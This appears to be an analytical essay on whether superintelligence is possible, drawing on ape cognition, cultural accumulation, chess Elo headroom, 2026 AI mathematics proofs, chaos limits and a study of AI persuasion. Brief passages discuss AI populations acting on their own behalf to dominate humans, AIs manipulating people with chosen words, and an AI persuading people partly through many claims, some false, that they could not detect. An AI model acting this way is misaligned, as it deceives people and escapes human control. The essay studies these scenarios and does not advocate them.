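Some people go further and say that apes are better than humans at certain kinds of raw thinking. Vinding writes that chimpanzees have the better working memory. The claim goes back to *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), in which Inoue and Matsuzawa tested Ayumu, the young chimpanzee de Waal admires. Five numerals appeared on a touch screen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. The shortest display left no time to look around the screen. Nine university students got steadily worse as the displays got shorter, but Ayumu did not.

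But Ayumu had practised a great deal, and the students hadn't practised at all. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people practice, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy of about 79 percent on the shortest display. Silberberg and Kearns put the untrained students' average at about 38 percent, so practice added around 40 points. Cook and Wilson (2010) then trained two students who did substantially better than Ayumu. Collins, in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, cites a 2022 review suggesting that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, give or take one, much like a child of four or five.

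This removes one reason to think that culture is humans' only advantage. It also fits Cantlon and Piantadosi's view that humans have more mental capacity than other apes. But the cultural account requires only that differences in individual ability be too small to explain the difference in achievement, not that chimpanzees be better at anything.

### Do other animals accumulate culture?

If culture explains the gap, other apes must lack some part of it. One suggestion is that they can't copy a skill they couldn't have invented alone. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push it shut. The box stood in the enclosures for three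 months with about 75 balls nearby, and no chimpanzee worked it out. The experimenters then trained one female in each of the two groups. Over 39 two-hour sessions per group, 14 of the other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after watching at least nine successes. Many never learned it, including one, Renate, who watched 406 times.

Bumblebees can do something similar. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one to reach sugar water. Three colonies without a trained bee had 36 to 72 hours with the closed boxes, spread over 12 or 24 days, and opened none. When the experimenters paired 15 untrained bees with trained ones, five learned to open the box.

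So humans are not the only animals that can copy a skill they couldn't invent. But neither experiment shows accumulation, because humans designed the solutions and no animal improved on them. Gunasekaram and colleagues, in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024), find some evidence of accumulation in wild chimpanzees, where in a few cases groups seem to have built complex sets of tools out of simpler ones, helped by contact between groups. One of the researchers called this cumulative culture "at an early stage of development" (University of Zurich, 2024). It has clear limits. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, four chimpanzees failed to learn to make stone flakes even from full demonstrations.

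Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that human culture is distinctive because it keeps spreading to new behaviours, not because it accumulates or is copied accurately. Animal cultures affect only a few behaviours, such as feeding and courtship.

A simple calculation shows how a slight difference between learners could produce a vast one between species. Suppose that each generation adds new know-how equal to a share *r* of what its group already has, and loses a share *l* because learners copy imperfectly. The stock of know-how then changes in each generation by a factor of

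1 + *r* − *l*.

If *r* is 2 percent and *l* is 3 percent, the stock shrinks until only what individuals can invent for themselves is left. If *l* is instead 1 percent, the stock grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations, or some 25,000 years for humans. Real history is far messier, but on these assumptions a modest change in the brain that cut learners' losses by two percentage points could have started the growth of culture without making any individual much cleverer.

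Brains and culture are therefore compatible explanations. Chimpanzees don't learn to read even if they spend years around books, so culture needs brains that are able to use it. Selection for learning from others may also improve individual thinking. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, where the two species lived in similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems.

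### What was evolution selecting for?

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses this history to argue against a sudden leap in AI. He grants that if evolution had been selecting chimpanzees' ancestors mainly for skill with technology, the human case would be alarming, because it would suggest that tripling the size of a mind and tuning it a little can transform what it achieves. But a chimpanzee's survival depends very little on technology, science or passing on culture, he says, so simple changes that would have made apes much better at these things could have been available for millions of years without spreading. Once such skills began to help survival, selection for them became strong and they improved quickly from a very low base.

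AI developers, by contrast, always want useful systems and take the easy improvements as they find them. A beginner's rapid progress in the first month of piano lessons is no reason to expect a concert pianist to improve as much next month. Christiano adds that natural selection can't look ahead, and that it acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from knowledge they pass on to the next generation. He therefore sees the human leap as evidence of a change in what evolution was selecting for, and as little evidence about intelligence.

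His argument is persuasive for the abilities that developers measure and train, but weaker for those they neglect. Today's language models learn most of what they know before release, and developers may have put much less effort into making them learn on the job for months, as a new employee does. If so, that ability could improve quickly once developers focus on it. Christiano accepts that abilities can jump like this while a single system is training, but he doesn't expect such jumps across the whole field, because many teams are looking for neglected improvements.

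Even if he is entirely right, his conclusion is about how quickly and smoothly AI will progress, and gradual progress can reach the same level as sudden progress. His argument should make us less confident that superintelligence will follow within two years of human-level AI, but it has much less bearing on whether superintelligence will ever exist.

### Can AI repeat the gain from culture?

Vinding thinks, contrary to the species-gap argument, that most of the leap happened between early humans and modern ones, over thousands of years in which language and technology improved each other. Early humans presumably had roughly the same potential to learn mathematics as modern humans, but nobody could teach it to them. He infers that a "brain innovation" in a single machine would not have effects comparable to all of human history, and that one AI is unlikely to suddenly take over progress.

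Even if the steps to language and cumulative technology can happen only once, extending them could still matter enormously. Britain in 1800 had already taken both of Vinding's unrepeatable steps and had science, yet it could not have built a jet engine or cured tuberculosis. All the advances since then came without any change in the brain. Vinding can answer that they took two centuries and that the knowledge spread to many countries along the way, which fits his picture of gradual and widely shared progress.

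Others add that language models have already received the boost that culture gave humans. Early humans had to develop culture and the ability to learn from it together, starting with almost none of either, whereas a language model starts with the internet. The stock of text will grow only slowly until AI systems start to make their own discoveries, so a slightly better learner would not have much more to learn from. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that draws on Henrich, goes further and claims that individual humans are hardly more intelligent than individual chimpanzees. It argues that data limits any mind, whatever it is made of, and that new data comes from slow trial and error in the real world.

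One of the two main replies is that AI can pass on knowledge in ways that humans can't. A surgeon trains for decades and most of her skill is lost when she dies, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI in minutes with everything it has learned. This is easiest when one system learns and the others are copies of it. Combining what a thousand copies have each learned separately is harder, although they can write it down for one another, as people do.

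In the calculation above, if perfect copying reduced the loss *l* from 1 percent to zero, know-how would grow by 2 percent per generation instead of 1 percent. After ten generations, the AI culture would be about 10 percent ahead of the human one, which is the kind of modest advantage Vinding would expect. After 1,000 generations, it would have about 19,000 times as much know-how. That would take 25,000 years at a human pace, but 19 years if a new AI generation came every week. Nobody knows whether AI could discover as much in a week as humans do in a generation, and it seems least likely where discoveries depend on slow experiments.

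The other reply is that a population of AIs could build a culture of its own and stop depending on ours. The program AlphaGo Zero is a small example. It learned go by playing against itself, and within days it surpassed what human players had worked out over centuries. *Limits to Learning* uses the same example to argue the opposite, because few real problems, unlike go, let a program practice without limit and always find out whether it succeeded. AI culture could therefore grow quickly in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and much more slowly in medicine, where someone has to wait to see whether the patient recovers.

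### Which conclusions survive

The cultural account doesn't weaken the claim that ability above the human level is possible, because that claim doesn't depend on how humans became powerful. And if human power comes from many minds that share what they learn, the most likely route to superintelligence may be what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, made up of many AIs that learn from one another.

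The cultural account counts most against the claim that small cognitive gains bring large practical gains. It holds that a modest change in the brain had vast effects because it started the accumulation of knowledge. That accumulation is already under way, so on this account a machine slightly cleverer than the best scientist would be something like one more excellent scientist, unless it also learned or shared knowledge much faster than people do.

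Someone who accepts this should lower her credence that greater intelligence brings vast gains at every level, which was 0.2 in the earlier example. If she lowers it to 0.05 and keeps *p* at 0.5, her credence that a further jump would have vast effects falls from 60 percent to just over 52 percent. But *p* now has to cover faster accumulation as well as new thresholds. If she doubts that AI could repeat the gain in either way and sets *p* at 0.2, her credence falls to 24 percent. Most of the drop therefore comes from the claim that the gain can't be repeated, which is the part of the cultural critique that the evidence from apes and explorers supports least.

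The claim that the more able species dominates still holds if ability means what a species can do collectively. A lone human is no match for a leopard, but humans came to control the leopard's habitat through weapons, farms and governments that no individual could have created. By the same reasoning, one brilliant but isolated machine would pose little threat to human dominance. A large population of AIs that accumulated knowledge faster than humans and acted on its own behalf would put humans in a position much closer to that of the other apes.

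## How far above the best humans can ability go?

Neither a second threshold nor faster accumulation could put AI far ahead of people if the best people were already close to the limit of what any mind can do. Headroom is how far ability at a task can rise above the best humans before reaching a limit. Some writers think there is no headroom in the sense that matters most, because humans can understand any idea.

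### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch defends this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls humans "universal explainers", meaning they can come to understand anything that any mind can. He models this idea on a result about computers. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, given enough time and memory. Later computers are faster and store more, but can't compute anything Turing's machine couldn't.

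Deutsch thinks the human mind made a similar jump to universality. In his view, people can invent and criticise explanations of any kind, so no subject is beyond them, as whole subjects are beyond chimpanzees. An AI could then differ from people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both by using computers. On this view the step from ape to human can't happen again, because there are no subjects that another mind could understand and people couldn't.

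Deutsch's claim is a conjecture that doesn't follow from Turing's theorem, because being able to run any computation is different from being able to understand everything. A patient person with a pencil could carry out every step of a program that proves theorems in a subject she has never studied. She would end up with the proofs but might still not understand them.

The theorem also ignores how much time and memory a computation takes. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, points out that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. If a language model does a trillion arithmetic operations to produce each word, a person doing one operation every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about 317,000 years per word, roughly as long as our species has existed. Kelly, a technology writer who thinks superhuman AI is a myth, concludes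 that silicon machines will never think much like humans at a useful speed. But his point equally undermines the idea that differences in speed and memory are minor.

A machine that thought exactly like a person but a million times faster would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. Deutsch can reply that people would have the same hardware to help them, but they would still be far slower if their own thinking were the slow part of the work. So AI could be far more capable than humans even if he is right. If he is wrong, some ideas are beyond humans, and a different kind of mind might understand them. Someone who finds Deutsch convincing therefore has reason to lower the part of *p* that stands for new kinds of understanding, but not the part that stands for doing the same things much faster.

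### More than one kind of ability

Kelly's main objection is that intelligence isn't a single dimension, which he thinks makes "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is unintelligent in other ways. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly argues in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always the ability to solve particular problems in a particular environment. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems.

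One mind can be better than another even if no single scale measures intelligence. A decathlete who beats a rival in all ten events is the better athlete, however one weighs the events. Bostrom defines superintelligence as exceeding humans by a large margin in virtually all domains, so applying his definition requires a scale for each domain but no way of combining them. Kelly and Chollet are right that a single number for intelligence would hide a lot, but the idea of superintelligence doesn't depend on one.

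The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it gives equal weight to every possible problem and most possible problems have no pattern. Even a genius can't predict a random series any better than by flipping a coin. The problems people care about do have patterns, and some methods are much better than others at finding them.

Kelly's better argument is that no design can be best at everything. Machines outdo any human at running, lifting and cutting, yet after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Perhaps AI will also remain a collection of specialists. But trade-offs are most severe when resources are fixed. A Swiss army knife is limited by having to fit in a pocket, while a data centre can hold a thousand specialist programs and another program that chooses among them. A language model can already hand a chess position to a chess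 engine. Few people have also ever wanted a machine that both digs ditches and threads needles, whereas several large companies are trying to build AI that does all mental work.

### Limits peculiar to brains

Kelly asks what evidence there is that humans aren't already at the limit of intelligence. He says every other physical quantity is finite, so intelligence must be too. That seems right, but a finite limit can be very far away. The maximum possible speed, the speed of light, is about 25 million times faster than the fastest sprinter.

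Several of the brain's limits come from biology rather than from the nature of thinking. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. The adult brain runs on about 20 watts, while a 100-megawatt data centre has five million times as much power. Neurons rarely fire more than about 200 times a second, whereas computer chips complete billions of cycles in a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so a signal takes a little over a thousandth of a second to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light in an optical fibre travels about 250 kilometres in that time, so parts of a computer that far apart could exchange signals as quickly as the two sides of a brain.

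These ratios show that a machine can exceed the limits on brains, but not how much ability it would gain, because a transistor does far less in one step than a neuron does. Brains also learn very efficiently. A child learns to talk from perhaps a hundred million words, while language models train on trillions. More material doesn't guarantee more thought either, since elephants have larger brains than humans.

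The physicist Stephen Hsu has an argument for headroom that doesn't depend on computers. In *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (2014), he starts from the finding that thousands of genetic variants affect human intelligence, each very slightly. Suppose there are 10,000, and that each has a helpful and an unhelpful version, equally common and equally strong. The number of helpful versions a person carries then varies like the number of heads in 10,000 tosses of a coin. The average is 5,000 and the standard deviation is

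√(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50.

A person with all 10,000 helpful versions would have 5,000 more than average, which is 100 standard deviations. The luckiest of eight billion people would be only about 6.3 standard deviations above average. Nobody has come near the best combination of existing variants, because chance almost never gives one person far more than half of the helpful versions.

The calculation assumes additivity, meaning each helpful variant adds the same amount regardless of the person's other variants. This is a reasonable approximation for differences among living people, but nobody has tested it at 20 standard deviations, let alone 100. Animal breeding gives it some support. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens of a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed, and at eight weeks the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much. But modern meat chickens are prone to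 lameness and heart failure, and a brain pushed equally far might also have problems.

Even if interactions between genes wiped out 85 percent of the gain Hsu predicts, 15 standard deviations would remain, slightly more than the 14.25 that the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence required in the earlier example. But there is no particular reason for the loss to stop at 85 percent. If Hsu is entirely right, evolution stopped well short of the best possible human brain. That is good evidence against a ceiling at the human level, but it is almost no help to someone trying to build an AI.

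### What a rating gap means

Games give the clearest measurements of headroom, because players meet and somebody wins. Chess uses the Elo system, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player's rating is *D* points higher, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A player with a 400-point Elo lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91 percent. With an 800-point lead, the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99 percent, so the weaker player can expect something like two draws and 98 losses in a hundred games.

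In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human chess player, had a rating of about 2,840, and the chess engine Stockfish had a rating of about 3,650 on one of the main computer lists. The gap of 810 points is approximate, because the engines on that list play each other rather than people. It is about as large as the gap between Carlsen and a strong club player, who has a rating of about 2,000.

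These ratings allow a rough check against the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence, which requires an AI's lead over the best human to be twice the best human's lead over the median professional. If the median chess professional is a grandmaster rated 2,500, Carlsen's lead is 340 points, so an AI must be 680 points above him, which Stockfish is. The definition uses standard deviations rather than Elo points, but the comparison shows that a margin of this kind is possible in a game that people have studied seriously for centuries.

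Handicap matches measure the same lead by how large a disadvantage an engine can overcome. In 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, then among the best players in the world, and gave him a different advantage each time, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. Komodo drew three games and won the fourth. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 when it started each game without a knight. By 2025 a version of another engine, Leela, trained for such games, was beating grandmasters despite starting without a knight, at least in fast games.

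Not every game has this much room. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and two perfect players always draw, so a superintelligence could do no better than the child. Draughts is much harder, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that it too is a draw with perfect play. Chess probably is as well, since the best engines draw with each other so often from the normal starting position that organisers make them start from unbalanced ones. The limit on ability therefore depends on the task, and can be just above the human level or far above it.

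Game records also help test Yudkowsky's drawing, which puts the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point. If human abilities were so close together, AI should have crossed the human range quickly. AI Impacts estimates that computers took about 49 years to get from beginner level to beyond the world champion at chess, and more than 30 years to do the same at go. On a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, AI went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years. These times depend on effort and money as well as on how far apart people's abilities are. Still, the drawing looks wrong for chess, where the gap between a beginner and the champion is well over twice the gap between the champion and Stockfish.

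### Mathematics in 2026

AI crossed the human range in mathematics much faster. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that AI models could barely solve any high-school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they began to settle questions that professionals had worked on for decades. Scores jumped similarly on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best AI score was about 5 percent when the set launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems. Because the model solved nearly all of them, the test can't show how much further its ability goes.

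Open problems have no maximum score. The best known are the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each one. One is whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that a smooth flow can break down. The company released a written proof and a second version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

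Mathematicians largely believe the result, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the written proof and the Lean version don't match. At one point the written proof controls a quantity by using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five because it uses a different argument. The Lean code therefore can't verify the written proof, although Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

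There is also some dispute about how much OpenAI proved. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* explains that the fluid in OpenAI's proof breaks down under an external force designed to make it do so. The official problem allows a smooth force, but many mathematicians care more about whether a fluid can break down without one. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming that it can. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* notes that their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

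The same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers thin out, which he had worked on with Anthropic's model Claude. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

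Checking that the Lean statement says what was intended matters more than it may seem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it doesn't exclude zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The same post examines a batch of 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but readers can easily assume that "checked in Lean" covers more than was actually checked.

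Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the problem "apparently" settled. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from December, welcomed the formally verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as historic but announced no prize for either problem, and said that a rigorous human understanding was still to come. OpenAI's October claim about a third problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics, deserves less weight because it covers only part of the problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* also objects that the official rules specifically exclude the kind of existence proof OpenAI produced.

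### Faster, or deeper?

It is hard to tell from these results whether AI can reach ideas that humans can't, or only reaches the same ideas sooner. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes and produced roughly 130 billion tokens (fragments of text), or nearly 100 billion words. A person thinking at 150 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 5,400 years to produce that many. Much of the agents' output was probably repetition and dead ends, but no human team could have explored so much in four days.

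But humans weren't far behind on either problem. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) says that mathematicians had been closing in on Navier–Stokes. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Other mathematicians are still checking it, and it may fail. If it holds up, a person proved the hypothesis at about the same time as AI did, which weakens the case for a deeper kind of machine ability.

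Alpöge's proof was also the joint work of a person and a machine. In a letter quoted in the thezvi blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he guided the work to the right setting, that Claude then "far outpaced" him, and that he doesn't yet fully understand the parts Claude worked out. This is close to a test of Deutsch's claim. A person reading the code at ten seconds a line, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 24 years to finish. Deutsch would say that the proof is still within human understanding, and Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify it a great deal. If they do, Deutsch will look right about what people can understand, even though the machine reached the result first.

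The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that proving theorems is the deepest part of mathematics. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, written in August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, he said that AI had shown very little sign of being able to ask good questions or open new fields, as the inventors of probability theory did. One line of a journal can hold more possible statements than there are particles in the observable universe, so a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still make no progress if it had to try them all. Mathematicians somehow go straight to the few that matter. Ord adds that a yes-or-no question contains all the information in the resulting theorem except the answer, which is one bit.

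Counting bits doesn't measure difficulty, though. Riemann's question takes a few lines to state, but the one missing bit took 167 years to find. Patel replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium problem even though it lacked the ability to ask powerful questions. That is a fair reply if the issue is whether AI can do astonishing things. But Ord's distinction still matters for whether AI is vastly better than humans at mathematics as a whole, and Alpöge's account supports him, since the human chose where to look. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann Hypothesis partly because a proof should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. According to Understanding AI, the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether Claude supplied either.

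### From one field to nearly all

If a machine is far better than every human at a task, human ability isn't the limit for that task. Stockfish is that much better at chess, and AI may be at proving theorems, although mathematics has no equivalent of the Elo rating to measure the gap. Neither result establishes whether the same is possible in medicine, law or management. Chess is a discouraging precedent, because computers overtook the world champion in 1997 and their skill never transferred to anything else.

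The mathematical results are better evidence than chess because they come from more general models, which also write software and answer legal questions. But mathematics is a favourable field, because a computer can check a proof quickly and reliably, which lets developers train a model on millions of attempts. Yudkowsky takes the Riemann proof to mean that the same methods should make AI very good at anything that can be tested definitively. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because wedding plans can't be tested quickly in large numbers. Forecasting and persuasion are even harder to judge, since chance and other people limit what any mind can achieve in them.

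How much these successes should raise the estimated chance of superintelligence depends on how closely abilities in different fields are linked. Suppose someone divides mental work into 20 fields and gives AI a 90 percent chance of eventually going far beyond the best humans in each. If the fields are independent, the chance of success in all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If one general method would work everywhere or nowhere, the chance is 90 percent. The actual degree of linkage is somewhere between these extremes, and the standard of "virtually all" fields is a little more lenient than all 20. The more that progress in mathematics carries over to fields where checking is slow, the closer the estimate should move to 90 percent.

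## How much would far greater intelligence achieve?

Even an AI that outthought the best experts in every field might not achieve vastly more than they do. Developing a new drug, for example, also takes laboratories and patients, which more thought doesn't supply. Returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an agent achieves in the world for a given gain in cognitive ability, are low wherever something other than intelligence is in short supply.

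"Vastly more capable" can therefore refer to ability or to achievement, and the same person could reasonably assign a probability of 80 percent to one and 30 percent to the other. Bostrom's definition concerns cognitive performance, so a machine meets it by thinking better than people do. Other definitions mix ability with achievement. Genewein and colleagues, for example, require a superintelligence to outdo in perhaps one year what a huge team of experts does in ten. If the task includes a drug trial that has to run for five years, no machine can finish it in one, and failing to do so would not be evidence that the machine lacked ability.

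### What no mind can predict

Some processes are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until they change the whole outcome. Heninger (2023) works through the example of pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about 5. An uncertainty of *u* at launch becomes *u* × 5ⁿ after *n* bounces, and prediction fails once it is as large as a disk. For disks about 2.4 centimetres across, this gives:

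| Uncertainty at launch | Bounces before prediction fails |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.4 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.7 |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the size of an atom | 12.0 |

In each row, the measurement is a thousand times more precise than in the row before, which extends the prediction by 4.3 bounces (ln 1000 / ln 5), or about two seconds if the ball hits a disk twice a second. Measurements also can't keep improving forever. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and that chaos can make it visible surprisingly quickly. Weather forecasts become worthless after about 15 days for similar reasons. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that some things about human brains are also unpredictable for this reason. That counts against stories in which an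 AI speaks one carefully chosen sentence and sets off a long chain of events that ends exactly as it planned.

But chaos limits prediction more than it limits control. *You can't predict a game of pinball* notes that players often improve by avoiding the chaotic parts of the game. A commenter on the forum version of Heninger's essay, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, similarly argues that plans can avoid relying on unpredictable things. Engineers can't predict which gusts an airliner will meet, so they build wings that withstand gusts and an autopilot that corrects for them. Speed helps with control, because a fast mind can measure and adjust more often. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts the limits on prediction but denies that they would stop an AI from outsmarting humanity.

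### Work that thinking can't speed up

Experiments take time, however clever the experimenter. Suppose a share *f* of a project's time can't be shortened and AI does the rest *s* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

If a ten-year drug project is half thinking and half waiting for results, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster would finish it in just over five years. Even infinite intelligence would need five years, so it would only double the project's speed.

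Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed such limits in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He uses the economic idea of marginal returns, or how much one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei asks what would still limit progress if intelligence were plentiful, and lists the speed of the physical world, missing data, chaos, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to restrict progress heavily at first, but thinks greater intelligence will eventually make it possible to get around most of them, except the laws of physics.

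In biology, Amodei predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. By the formula above, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if *f* is no more than a tenth, which looks optimistic for a field full of slow trials. He argues that better ideas would also shorten the trials. Many trials are slow because the drug barely works, and a small benefit is hard to tell from chance. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. The first Covid-19 vaccines worked very well and reached the public in under a year.

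So intelligence can reduce *f*, though how far depends on the problem. A treatment meant to prevent dementia 20 years later will take a long time to test unless someone finds an early sign that reliably predicts the disease. The formula also applies to only one project at a time. With enough laboratories and volunteers, a large population of AIs could run thousands of projects side by side, even if each went only twice as fast as before.

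### Power from tools

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that debates about superintelligence should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. They say human power comes from technology, since people today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors yet can alter the planet's climate. They regard AI as another such tool, and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who are using it.

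Like the cultural account of the gap between humans and other apes, this doesn't show how much more would be achieved if the minds that invent and use the tools got better. And an AI, like Stockfish, can hardly beat people who are free to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a human working with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it.

Their more informative claim is that few real-world tasks are like chess. They think the main human limitation is speed, and most work doesn't need superhuman speed. On other tasks, much of the remaining error comes from chance, and people are already close to the lowest error anyone could achieve. As a test, they predict that AI won't "be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

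Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction applies to trained humans, and "particularly" to "teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". Persuasion counts only if it leaves the persuaded person worse off. They criticise earlier tests in which people merely said whether they believed a claim, or gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. They also admit that it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human failings, such as poor calibration or limited patience.

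### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the table gives the average shift in opinion compared with that group.

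| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best from a tournament of 1,154 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 3 weeks' notice and 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

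The debaters chose the topics and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, they shifted opinion by 9.7 points, still 4.1 fewer than the AI in the same experiment. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately, none of the estimates exceeded the AI's.

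The AI seems to have won by writing more. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the experimenters held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

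In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These results meet part of Narayanan and Kapoor's conditions. The humans had training, and the AI's immediate lead was large enough to count as meaningful. But nobody in these experiments acted seriously against their own interest. Changing an opinion about policy requires no sacrifice, and giving away a £1 bonus is a smaller version of the test Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed. The humans also worked alone and without tools, and the chat program blocked copying and pasting, so they couldn't reuse prepared paragraphs. If volume explains the AI's lead,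 a team of debaters with a shared file of arguments might have closed much of the gap.

The results count more strongly against the reasoning behind the prediction. If people were already close to the limit of persuasion by text, no system could have outperformed world champions by 50%. And the advantage came from speed, which Narayanan and Kapoor had called irrelevant in most areas.

It is less clear whether the AI's lead would matter in practice. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which might be no effect at all. In a new round of donations about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. The experiments covered only text conversations between strangers.

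### Forecasters against AI

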